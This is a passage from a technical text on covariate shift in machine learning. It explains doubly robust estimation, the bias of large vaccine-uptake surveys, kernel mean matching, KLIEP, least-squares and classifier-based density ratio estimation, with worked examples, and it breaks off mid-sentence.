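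*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) gives credit scoring as an example of a mismatch between training and use, because lenders train models on approved customers and apply them to applicants they would have rejected. Weighting can work if approval depended only on recorded income and debts. If a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression, the lender has Heckman's problem of selection on something missing from the data. And if the lender turned down everyone below some income, it has no repayment records for them to weight. Researchers estimating treatment effects face the same problem when some kinds of patients never receive a treatment, and they often respond by trimming the sample to the region of overlap.

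### Doubly robust estimation

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on weights can fit a model of the outcome and average its predictions over the target inputs. Doubly robust estimators combine this with weighting, and they are consistent (they converge on the right answer as the data grow) if either the outcome model or the weights do. The idea comes from work by James Robins and colleagues on missing data and treatment effects. Let h(x) be the outcome model, ŵ(x) the estimated weight, x_1, …, x_n the source inputs and x̃_1, …, x̃_m the target inputs. The estimate of the average label in the target is

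μ̂ = (1/m) · Σ h(x̃_j) + (1/n) · Σ ŵ(x_i) · [y_i − h(x_i)].

The first part averages the model's predictions over the target. The second part uses the labelled source data to estimate the error in those predictions and correct for it.

The bias has a simple form. Write h*(x) for the true regression function, the average label at each x, and treat h and ŵ as fixed. By the importance-weighting identity, the target average of h is E_S[w(x)·h(x)] and the true answer is E_S[w(x)·h*(x)]. The expected correction is E_S[ŵ(x)·(h*(x) − h(x))]. Adding the correction to the first part and subtracting the true answer gives

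bias = E_S[(ŵ(x) − w(x)) · (h*(x) − h(x))].

The bias involves the product of the error in the weights and the error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right, and small if both are only slightly wrong.

In the two-group example, suppose the outcome model predicts that the classifier's error rate is 12% for the young and 26% for the old, when the true rates are 10% and 30%. Its predictions alone give a target error of 23.2%. With the correct weights of 0.25 and 4, the correction adds 2.8 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true value of 26%. With the mistaken weights of 0.5 and 3 from the earlier example, the correction adds only 1.6 points. The resulting estimate of 24.8% is still closer to the truth than the 22% those weights give on their own. This improvement isn't guaranteed when both the weights and the outcome model are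 wrong, since a large error in the weights can multiply an error in the outcome model. Lee and Ma caution that at least one of the two must be accurate, and that regions of little overlap need care.

Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2023), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, carried the method over to training under covariate shift. They choose the model f that minimizes

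(1/n) · Σ ŵ(x_i) · [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (h(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/m) · Σ (h(x̃_j) − f(x̃_j))².

The last sum trains f on the target inputs, using predictions from h, the pilot model, in place of the missing labels. If h is right, the bracket in the first sum averages to the variance of y at each x, which doesn't depend on f, so with enough data, errors in the weights don't affect the fitted f. If the weights are right, the two terms containing h cancel on average, leaving the weighted loss for f. Kato and colleagues estimate ŵ and h on one half of the data and compute the loss on the other half, then swap the halves and add the results. This prevents ŵ and h from fitting noise in the examples used to correct them.

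In their simulations, with 1,000 source and 500 target examples, the benefit depended on whether the model class contained the true regression function, that is, whether it was well-specified. The figures below are mean squared errors for a quadratic true function and independent inputs. Noise alone contributes about 1 to each figure.

| Method | Misspecified (straight-line) model | Well-specified model |
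|---|---|---|
| Unweighted least squares | 7.30 | 1.01 |
| Weighted least squares | 3.82 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust | 3.09 | 1.08 |

Weighting brought most of the improvement for the misspecified model, and double robustness added the rest. For the well-specified model, both corrections slightly increased the error. When the true function was logistic, correction reduced a misspecified model's error only from 0.194 to 0.189. Kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that Kato and colleagues used without weights, had an error of 1.03 in the quadratic setting, far below every version of the misspecified model. They attribute the doubly robust method's advantage mainly to the flexible pilot model inside it. A developer who can deploy such a model directly may therefore have little use for the correction, which is more relevant when the final model must be simple.

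The theoretical case for the method concerns how fast the errors shrink. Lee and Ma bound the excess target risk, the amount by which the trained model's risk exceeds the lowest possible in its class, by

4 · (error in ŵ) · (error in h) + terms for limited samples and the complexity of the model class.

Both errors are root mean squares over the source. If each falls as n^(−1/4), their product falls as n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples and constants of 1, each error is 0.1 and their product contributes 0.01 before the factor of 4. To match that rate, ordinary weighting would need the error in the weights alone to fall as n^(−1/2), which flexible estimators seldom achieve. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, Lee and Ma prove that the excess risk falls faster, as 1/n, even if both ŵ and h are poor. But all these results assume a well-specified model, for which unweighted training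 also finds the right function given enough data. They therefore provide little evidence about misspecified models, where the simulations showed the largest gains.

### Large weighted surveys of vaccine uptake

Researchers can rarely check a weighted estimate against the truth. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

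| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | About 250,000 a week | About 75,000 per wave | About 1,000 per wave |
| Recruitment | Active Facebook users | Texts and emails to a sample of households | Panel recruited by mail from a list of addresses |
| Main weighting variables | Age, gender, state | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party |
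| Overestimate, mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, whereas Delphi–Facebook's intervals were so narrow that they had almost no chance of doing so. The CDC's count may be slightly off, but even if it were off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook's estimate would still be at least 14 points too high.

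The usual effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), measures how much information is lost to unequal weights. It was about 170,000 a week for Delphi–Facebook, but the formula doesn't account for bias. Bradley and colleagues instead calculated the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. By April 2021, this was fewer than 10 people for Delphi–Facebook. Such a small number is plausible because a random sample of ten has a standard error of only about 16 percentage points when half the population is vaccinated.

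They explain the result with an exact formula for the error of an unweighted survey:

sample mean − population mean = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ.

The error in a survey's estimate of the population mean of y is ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where N is the size of the population, n is the number of respondents, σ is the standard deviation of y in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and y. Under random sampling, ρ is around 1/√N, which is small enough to offset the large square root. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. For a weighted survey, ρ becomes the correlation between y and the weight a person receives, with non-respondents given a weight of zero, and the effective sample size replaces n. With 255 million adults, an effective sample of 170,000 and σ of about 0.5, a correlation of 0.009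 produces an error of 17 percentage points.

Missing weighting variables account for part of the error. After weighting, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the Delphi–Facebook sample in late March 2021 but 39% of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. If the Household Pulse's vaccination rates by education were correct, this imbalance would account for roughly 3 points of Delphi–Facebook's 11-point overestimate at the time. But the Household Pulse weighted on education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Within groups of the same age, race and education, its respondents were probably more likely to be vaccinated than other people, so p(y|x) differed between the sample and the population. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship and rural residence as possible reasons. Neither large survey recorded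 partisanship, so neither could have weighted on it.

When Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, its error grew by one point, to an overestimate of 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high. The difference in how the two samples were recruited therefore mattered far more than the choice of weighting variables, although Axios–Ipsos also asked its question differently, which may have contributed to the gap. The large surveys were also unreliable for trends, because their errors grew from a few points in January to the May figures. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if nobody's willingness to respond changed, because vaccination may have become more closely related to willingness to answer surveys once it depended more on personal choice than on eligibility.

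Evidence from other countries supports the finding about bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) reports that in India, the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey with about 2,700 responses. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, and 24 of those 29 were too high. The median absolute error was 9.8 percentage points. However, a small sample does not itself prevent error, since two of three other small or medium-sized American surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC figure.

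From June 2021, a panel run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the official CDC count of vaccinations. This makes the estimate of vaccine uptake correct by construction and may help with related questions, such as willingness to get vaccinated. The method is weighting by label, as in the diagnostic-test example, with the label's share in the target taken from the CDC count.

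## Kernel mean matching and KLIEP

A survey designer knows each person's selection probability, but a developer with two collections of images or medical records has only the inputs and must estimate w(x) from them. Kernel mean matching and the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) are two early methods that estimate this ratio directly, rather than estimating p_S(x) from the source inputs and p_T(x) from the target inputs and then dividing.

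### Estimating the two densities separately

Dividing by an estimated density magnifies the estimate's errors where the density is small. Suppose that at some input p_T(x) is 0.02 and p_S(x) is 0.01, so the true weight is 2. If the developer estimates p_S(x) as 0.002, the weight becomes 10. At an input where both densities are 0.4, the same error of 0.008 changes the weight by only 2%. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2007), warn that small errors in the source density can give some examples far too much influence. The problem is worst where source data are scarce, which is also where the true weights tend to be largest.

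Density estimation is itself hard when there are many inputs. Kernel density estimation, the usual method when the shape of the density is unknown, places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps, so it needs data near every place where the density matters. Dividing the range of each input into ten intervals gives 10 cells for one input and 10 billion for ten inputs, so with ten inputs even a million examples leave nearly all the cells empty. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, note that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

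The ratio can be much simpler than either density. Suppose there are 20 inputs, all independent and standard normal in the source, and the target differs only in that the first input has a mean of 1 instead of 0. The factors for the other 19 inputs cancel, which leaves

w(x) = exp(x_1 − 1/2).

A developer who estimates the densities separately has to model all 20 inputs in both samples, and the errors in the two estimates don't cancel. A good parametric model makes the task easier. For example, if the developer knows that both distributions are normal, they only have to estimate the means and covariances. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) acknowledge this exception in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, but note that a suitable model may not be available.

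### Matching feature means

With the right weights, the weighted source average of any function of x equals its target average. Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced, looks for weights that make these averages agree for a large family of functions. Matching one average is not enough to determine the weights. If the average age is 40 in the source and 50 in the target, many sets of weights produce a weighted average of 50, including one that ignores everyone not aged exactly 50. Matching the average of age squared as well rules out some of these sets, and each further function rules out more.

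Kernels make it possible to match infinitely many averages at once. A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of how similar two inputs are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows beyond the width σ. Each kernel corresponds to a feature map Φ, which turns an input into a list of features whose inner products are the kernel values: Φ(x) · Φ(x′) = k(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel the list is infinitely long, but nobody has to write it down, because the calculations need only the inner products. The average of Φ(x) over a dataset is its feature mean. Combinations of the features form the kernel's function space (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and if two datasets have the same feature mean, every function in that space has the same average in both.

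Let β_i be the weight of source example i, with x_1, …, x_n the source inputs and x̃_1, …, x̃_m the target inputs. Kernel mean matching minimizes the squared distance between the weighted source mean and the target mean,

‖(1/n) · Σ β_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) · Σ Φ(x̃_j)‖²,

subject to

0 ≤ β_i ≤ B for every i, and |(1/n) · Σ β_i − 1| ≤ ε.

Multiplying out the square, dropping a constant and rescaling gives the equivalent objective

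½ · Σ_i Σ_l β_i β_l k(x_i, x_l) − Σ_i κ_i β_i, where κ_i = (n/m) · Σ_j k(x_i, x̃_j).

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It is convex, so standard software can find its global minimum. The number κ_i is large when many target inputs lie near x_i, which raises β_i. The double sum is large when heavily weighted source inputs lie close together, which lowers the weights where the source is dense. The largest weights therefore go to source examples in regions where the target is dense and the source is sparse.

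### A calculation by hand

Suppose the source inputs are 0 and 2, the target inputs are 1.5 and 2, and the average weight must be exactly 1, so that β_1 + β_2 = 2. With σ = 1, the kernel values are k(0, 2) = 0.135, k(0, 1.5) = 0.325, k(2, 1.5) = 0.882 and k(2, 2) = 1. Since n and m are equal,

κ_1 = 0.325 + 0.135 = 0.460

κ_2 = 0.882 + 1 = 1.882,

and the objective is

½β_1² + ½β_2² + 0.135 · β_1β_2 − 0.460 · β_1 − 1.882 · β_2.

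Substituting β_1 = 2 − β_2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

(β_2 − β_1) · (1 − 0.135) = 1.882 − 0.460,

so β_2 − β_1 is about 1.64. The weights are 0.18 for the source input at 0 and 1.82 for the one at 2.

The weights depend on the kernel width σ. As σ becomes very large, they approach 0.25 and 1.75, because a very wide kernel mainly compares the averages of the inputs. The weighted source mean is then (0.25 × 0 + 1.75 × 2)/2 = 1.75, which equals the target mean. With σ = 0.1, the target input at 1.5 is too far from both source inputs to have any influence, and the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. In a larger sample, a very narrow kernel leaves almost every target input without a source neighbour, and the weights become nearly equal.

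The cap B limits how much any one example can count. In the calculation with σ = 1, a cap of 1.5 would force the weights to 0.5 and 1.5. A low cap reduces the variance of the weighted average but introduces bias wherever the true ratio is above B. The tolerance ε is needed because the true weights average exactly 1 over the whole source distribution, but their average over a finite sample will differ a little from 1.

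Huang and colleagues set B to 1,000 and ε to 1 − 1/√n in their experiments. With 100 source examples, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. The weights then add up to at most 190, so none can reach 1,000 and the cap has no effect. In small samples, the kernel width was therefore the main control on the weights.

### When the weights equal the density ratio

With unlimited data, both feature means are exact, and setting β(x) = w(x) makes the distance between them zero because w(x) · p_S(x) = p_T(x). This requires common support and a cap B no smaller than the maximum of w(x).

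Weights other than w(x) might also make the distance zero, unless the kernel is characteristic, meaning no two distributions have the same feature mean. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every width. If some β(x) with an average of 1 makes the distance zero, then β(x) · p_S(x) is a distribution with the same feature mean as p_T(x). With a characteristic kernel, the two distributions must be equal, so β(x) equals w(x) wherever the source has inputs.

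The weights do not always have to equal w(x) if a developer wants only the average label in the target. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (Yu and Szepesvári, 2012) considers this case. If the true regression function belongs to the kernel's function space, any weights that match the feature means give the right average. In the calculation by hand, the very wide kernel matched the mean of the input, so its weights would give the right average for any label that is linear in x, whatever the true density ratio.

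The guarantees are weaker for finite samples. Huang and colleagues show that with the true weights, the distance between the two feature means is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(B²/n + 1/m). The number of input variables does not appear in this expression, which is an advantage over density estimation. But if B doubles, the source sample size n must quadruple to keep the B²/n term the same. The result also does not guarantee that each β_i is close to w(x_i).

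Yu and Szepesvári bound the error in the estimated average label. If the regression function is in the kernel's function space, which they call nearly impossible, the bound falls as n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. Under more realistic smoothness assumptions, the bound falls more slowly. With exponents of −1/4, for example, halving it takes 16 times the data. If the kernel suits the regression function badly, the bound falls only as a power of the logarithm of the sample size. When that power is −1, halving the bound means roughly squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand examples to a million.

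Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions in this theory. Functions in the usual kernel spaces are bounded, so they cannot represent a ratio that grows without limit. Liu and colleagues use kernel mean matching to estimate the relative density ratio, which stays bounded, and then convert it to w(x). *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) drops the requirement that examples be independent, which environmental measurements taken close together in space or time usually violate. It replaces n in the bound with a smaller number that reflects the correlation between examples. The correction matters most when the loss changes smoothly with the inputs, because neighbouring measurements then provide little new information. Confidence intervals based on it came close to their intended coverage in simulations, and on real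 monitoring data they excluded the true value much less often than intervals that assume independence.

### Experiments with kernel mean matching

The best-known test of the method uses a breast cancer dataset of 699 tumours, each described by nine integer scores and labelled benign or malignant. To create a shift, Huang and colleagues selected the training examples in one of three biased ways and left the test examples unselected.

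- **One input.** A tumour whose score on a chosen input was 5 or less entered the training set with a probability of 20%, and any other tumour with a probability of 80%. They repeated this for each of the nine inputs.
- **All inputs jointly.** The probability of selection fell with a tumour's distance from the average tumour.
- **The label.** Benign tumours entered with a probability of 10% and malignant ones with a probability of 90%.

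The classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin it can. In all three schemes, weights from kernel mean matching reduced its test error compared with no weighting. In another run, with selection based on the main direction of variation in the inputs, the error fell from 5.0% to 3.3%.

Weighting improved the results in the third scheme even though selection by label violates the covariate shift assumption. The selection raises the share of malignant tumours from about one third to about 82%. But the nine scores almost determine the label, unlike the result of the diagnostic test discussed earlier, so p(y|x) hardly changes for most tumours and the change in label proportions shifts the distribution of the inputs. The estimated weights were indeed roughly proportional to the inverse of the true selection probabilities.

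Kernel mean matching had a lower average error than no weighting in all 23 of Huang and colleagues' experiments, which covered 18 datasets, including breast cancer. They counted it as the most accurate method in 13, ahead of weights based on the true selection probabilities. It also beat the exact density ratio when they fitted a straight line to a cubic curve. Estimated weights can do better than true ones because they correct for chance imbalances in the sample as well as for the shift. In the example with young and old people, suppose the source sample of 1,000 contains 180 old people instead of the expected 200. The true weights, 0.25 for young people and 4 for old people, then give old people 78% of the total weight, whereas weights that match the target sample would give them 80%.

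The baselines in these experiments were often weak. In the 12 regression tasks, always predicting the average label would give an error of roughly 1. The unweighted models had errors of 1 or more in eight of these tasks, and in six of them the error was still above 1 after weighting. On one dataset, weighting reduced the error from 10 to 1.9. Huang and colleagues remark that they used rather wide kernels, which produce smooth functions, and that the method seems to help with such kernels. They found no improvement on datasets with smaller samples.

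In a 2009 chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Gretton and colleagues repeated the breast cancer experiments with support vector machines of varying regularization, which controls how closely a classifier can follow the data. Weighting brought large gains when the classifier was too smooth, but usually brought no gain or a slight loss once they tuned its complexity. The large gains in the earlier experiments were therefore partly due to badly chosen models.

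Researchers still use kernel mean matching, partly because it keeps the weights bounded. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, apply it to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their bound on the error in this probability has one term that grows with the distance between the feature means and another that grows as the effective sample size falls. Kernel mean matching minimizes the distance, and the cap on the weights helps keep the effective sample size up. On molecular property prediction, their method reduced the gap between intended and actual coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) also matches feature means, but uses this to value training datasets.

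### How KLIEP works

KLIEP estimates the ratio as a function that one can evaluate at any input. Sugiyama and colleagues model it as a sum of Gaussian bumps,

ŵ(x) = Σ α_ℓ · exp(−‖x − c_ℓ‖² / (2σ²)), with every α_ℓ ≥ 0.

The centres c_ℓ are target inputs because the ratio is large where the target is dense and the source is sparse, and approximating a function takes more kernels where it is large than where it is close to zero. To save computation, the method uses at most 100 centres, chosen at random from the target inputs.

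Multiplying the source density by the estimated ratio gives an estimate of the target density, p̂_T(x) = ŵ(x) · p_S(x). KLIEP chooses the coefficients α_ℓ to bring this estimate as close as possible to p_T(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = ∫ p_T(x) · log[p_T(x) / (ŵ(x) · p_S(x))] dx

= ∫ p_T(x) · log[p_T(x) / p_S(x)] dx − ∫ p_T(x) · log ŵ(x) dx.

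The first integral does not depend on the coefficients. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the second integral, which is the average of log ŵ(x) over the target. Both densities have dropped out of the problem, since the average over the target inputs can stand in for the integral:

maximize (1/m) · Σ log ŵ(x̃_j).

On its own, this objective has no maximum, because doubling ŵ everywhere always increases it. But p̂_T(x) has to integrate to 1, so the average of ŵ(x) over the source must be 1. In the sample, this becomes the normalization constraint

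(1/n) · Σ ŵ(x_i) = 1.

The constraint acts like a budget, in which a high weight costs more where source examples are common. In the two-group example, let ŵ_y be the weight of young people and ŵ_o that of old people. KLIEP would maximize 0.2 · log ŵ_y + 0.8 · log ŵ_o subject to 0.8 · ŵ_y + 0.2 · ŵ_o = 1. At the maximum, a little more of the budget must bring the same gain in either group, so

0.2 / (0.8 · ŵ_y) = 0.8 / (0.2 · ŵ_o),

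which gives ŵ_o = 16 · ŵ_y. The constraint then becomes 4 · ŵ_y = 1, and the weights are 0.25 and 4, the true density ratios.

With Gaussian bumps there is no such simple formula, but the problem is convex, so a basic iterative algorithm reaches the global optimum. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues describe the algorithm in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, the conference version of the work. Let b_ℓ be the average height of bump ℓ over the source inputs.

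1. Start with positive coefficients α_ℓ.
2. Move the coefficients a small step in the direction that increases the objective fastest.
3. Adjust them so that Σ b_ℓ α_ℓ = 1, which is the normalization constraint.
4. Set any negative coefficients to zero, and rescale the rest to satisfy the constraint again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the coefficients stop changing.

Many coefficients usually end up at zero, which makes ŵ(x) quick to evaluate.

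A developer can choose KLIEP's width σ by cross-validating the KLIEP objective. The prediction model's cross-validation error is unsuitable for this because the ordinary version estimates the source error, and the importance-weighted version needs the weights, which depend on σ. The developer splits the target inputs into, say, five parts. For each candidate width, they fit ŵ to four parts, compute the average of log ŵ(x) on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been held out once. They then pick the width with the highest average score across the five parts. This procedure needs no labels and keeps all the source examples in use, which helps when they are few.

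Sugiyama and colleagues illustrate the effect of kernel width using an example with one input variable. The source is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the target is normal with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Half of the target lies above 2, but only about 2% of the source does, or four or five of the 200 source examples. The true ratio at 2 is about 15. The estimated ratio fluctuated strongly with a narrow kernel and was too flat with a wide one. Over 100 repetitions, the cross-validation score followed the true objective closely and led to a reasonable width. However, this kind of cross-validation can fail under some conditions in density estimation, and Sugiyama and colleagues leave open whether it can also fail for KLIEP.

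They also prove that the estimate converges. With a fixed set of bumps, the error relative to the best function of that form shrinks as n^(−1/2) when both samples have size n. With bumps centered on the target inputs, it shrinks slightly more slowly. The proofs assume that the true ratio is bounded above and away from zero, which is a form of strict overlap.

### KLIEP's simulations and benchmarks

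Sugiyama and colleagues tested the weights themselves on the shifted normal distributions described above, with 1 to 20 inputs, 100 source examples and 1,000 target examples. They knew the true ratio, so they could measure the error in the weights directly. The error from kernel density estimation rose sharply with the number of inputs, while KLIEP's remained much lower. Kernel mean matching did well at some kernel widths and badly at others. KLIEP also significantly outperformed logistic regression, but Kanamori and colleagues later pointed out that the logistic regression in that comparison had no regularization. When they added it, logistic regression was among the most accurate methods in the same simulation.

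A second set of experiments measured prediction error on nine regression and classification datasets with 7 to 21 inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1, chose one input at random, and accepted each candidate target example with probability min(1, 4x²), where x is its value on that input. An example with a value of 0.1 had a 4% chance of acceptance, and one with a value of 0.5 or more was always accepted. They trained on 100 source examples, used 500 target examples and repeated each experiment 100 times. They limited the prediction model to 50 kernels so that it would be misspecified. The table gives errors relative to the same model without weights, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

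| Dataset | KLIEP | Separate densities | Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.01 | Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.3 | Kernel mean matching, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin-8fm (regression) | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.95 |
| abalone (regression) | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| ringnorm (classification) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| twonorm (classification) | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
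| Average of all nine | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.20 |

Weights from separate density estimates increased the error on seven of the nine datasets, so ignoring the shift would usually have worked better. KLIEP reduced the average error on all nine, but only by 5% overall. On most datasets, the error of individual runs varied by 30% or more around the mean, so a developer training one model could easily miss this gain.

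The errors for kernel mean matching depend heavily on the width. At a width of 0.01, hardly any source input has a target input nearby, and the weights are probably almost equal, which would explain why the errors barely differ from those without weights. At 1, the error nearly doubled on kin-8fm but fell on abalone and ringnorm. If the developer had known the best of the three widths for each dataset, the average error would have been 0.95, the same as KLIEP's. KLIEP's advantage in this comparison is therefore that it has a way to choose the width.

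### Tuning, new inputs and cost

| | Kernel mean matching | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One weight for each source example | A function ŵ(x) |
| Choice of kernel width | No built-in method | Cross-validation on target inputs |
| Unknowns to solve for | n weights | At most 100 coefficients |
| Computing time as n grows | Rises sharply | Hardly changes |

Kernel mean matching lacks a tuning method because it gives weights only for the source examples in the program, leaving no estimate to evaluate on held-out inputs. The minimized distances can't be compared across widths either, because changing the width changes the scale of the distance. A common rule of thumb sets σ to the median distance between examples. Kanamori and colleagues tried this in the simulation with shifted normal distributions and found that kernel mean matching performed poorly, which they attribute to the width. Weighting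 additional source examples also requires solving the whole program again, whereas KLIEP's function gives their weights immediately.

Kernel mean matching compares every source example with every other. With 100,000 source examples, the kernel values fill a table of 10 billion entries, or about 80 gigabytes at standard precision. KLIEP uses the source examples only through the averages b_ℓ, which it computes once. Cross-validation adds to KLIEP's computation, since five parts and nine candidate widths require 45 fits before the final one. If the developer already has a good width, kernel mean matching only has to be solved once, so it can take less computation than KLIEP on a small dataset.

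Both methods return weights even when common support fails. In kernel mean matching, a large remaining distance between the feature means can be a warning sign. In KLIEP, a bump on a target input far from all source inputs has a b_ℓ close to zero, so its coefficient can become very large while using almost none of the budget. This improves the objective, but no source example is close enough to receive the high weight. Laghuvarapu and colleagues modify kernel mean matching for such cases by also choosing weights for the target inputs, so that the program can leave out those with no counterpart in the source.

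## Least-squares, classifier and neural estimates of the density ratio

KLIEP needs an iterative search for its coefficients, and kernel mean matching has no built-in way to choose its kernel width. Least-squares fitting avoids both problems, because a formula gives its coefficients directly and cross-validation can be used to choose the kernel width. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and convert its probabilities into weights.

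### Least-squares fitting

Let v(x) be a candidate for the density ratio. Kanamori and colleagues choose the candidate with the smallest mean squared error over the source, a method they call least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). Expanding the square gives

½E_S[(v(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_S[v(x)²] − E_S[w(x) · v(x)] + ½E_S[w(x)²].

Nobody knows w(x), but the last term does not depend on v, and the importance-weighting identity turns E_S[w(x) · v(x)] into E_T[v(x)]. It is therefore enough to minimize

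½E_S[v(x)²] − E_T[v(x)].

A developer can estimate both averages from unlabelled inputs.

As in KLIEP, v(x) is a sum Σ θ_ℓ φ_ℓ(x) of at most 100 Gaussian functions. Let H be the matrix of source averages of φ_ℓ(x) · φ_k(x), and h the vector of target averages of φ_ℓ(x). The objective becomes ½θᵀHθ − hᵀθ. LSIF minimizes this plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients θ_ℓ, with the constraint that none is negative. An algorithm can trace the solution across all penalty strengths, but numerical errors accumulate as it does so.

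Kanamori and colleagues therefore recommend a simpler version, unconstrained LSIF (uLSIF). It allows negative coefficients at first and adds a ridge penalty, ½λθᵀθ. Setting the derivative to zero gives (H + λI)θ = h, where I is the identity matrix, so

θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h.

Any negative coefficients then become zero. The whole computation is one system of at most 100 linear equations.

In the two-group example, let φ_1 be 1 for young people and 0 for old people, and φ_2 the reverse. H then has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and h is (0.2, 0.8). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8/0.2 = 4, the true ratios. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. The penalty hardly changes the weight of the young but cuts the weight of the old by a third, because it has the most effect where source data are scarce. The weights also no longer average 1 over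 the source data. Rescaling them so that they do gives 0.31 and 3.75, which are much closer to the true ratios overall.

Scoring a kernel width and penalty for uLSIF by leave-one-out cross-validation takes about as much computation as fitting the model once. Leaving out one example changes H only slightly, so a standard matrix formula gives the new solution without solving the equations again. In Kanamori and colleagues' experiments, uLSIF was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster than the competing methods. Their theory assumes that the number of target inputs grows faster than the square of the number of source inputs.

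uLSIF and KLIEP fix their bumps in advance, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out, whereas a neural network can learn its own features. But a very flexible network trained on the least-squares objective needs some form of regularization, because it can lower the empirical objective without limit by raising v(x) at the sampled target inputs while keeping it low at the sampled source inputs. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) trains neural networks and boosted trees to predict log w(x), which keeps the weights positive, and stops training early according to the loss on a held-out fifth of the data.

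### Turning a classifier into weights

As with the propensity score, the developer pools the two samples, which may now differ in size. With n source inputs and m target inputs, and z equal to 1 for a target input and 0 for a source input, Bayes' rule gives

P(z = 1 | x) = m · p_T(x) / [m · p_T(x) + n · p_S(x)].

Dividing this by P(z = 0 | x) and rearranging gives

w(x) = (n/m) · P(z = 1 | x) / P(z = 0 | x).

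The factor n/m corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Suppose the developer has 1,000 source inputs, 200 of them old people, and 500 target inputs, 400 of them old people. A good classifier gives an old person a probability of 400/600, or two thirds, of coming from the target. The odds are 2 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/500 gives the correct weight of 4. Without the correction, every weight would be halved. The model with the smallest weighted loss would stay the same, but the estimated target risk would also be halved, and any penalty on the model's complexity would count twice as much relative to the loss.

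Logistic regression, the simplest such classifier, assumes that the log odds are linear in the inputs. This holds exactly in the earlier example with 20 normal inputs, where only the mean of the first one changed and log w(x) is x_1 − 1/2. If the variances differ too, the classifier also needs squares and products of the inputs.

An accurate classifier can still give bad weights, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each probability falls, while the weights depend on the probabilities themselves and are very sensitive to them near 1. With samples of equal size, a probability of 95% gives a weight of 19 and a probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, so an overconfident classifier can make a weight about five times too large. The classifier should therefore be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 95% come from the target. Calibration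 is also not sufficient by itself, since a classifier that gave every input a probability of 50% would be perfectly calibrated on equal samples, but its weights would all be 1 and would not correct the shift.

Overfitting is also a problem, because the developer needs weights for the same source examples that trained the classifier. A network that has memorized these examples will give each one a near-zero probability of coming from the target, and therefore a near-zero weight. One remedy is to split the sample, as Kato and colleagues do in doubly robust estimation.

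### One family of losses

Least squares, logistic regression and KLIEP all minimize a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated ratios. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, writes it as

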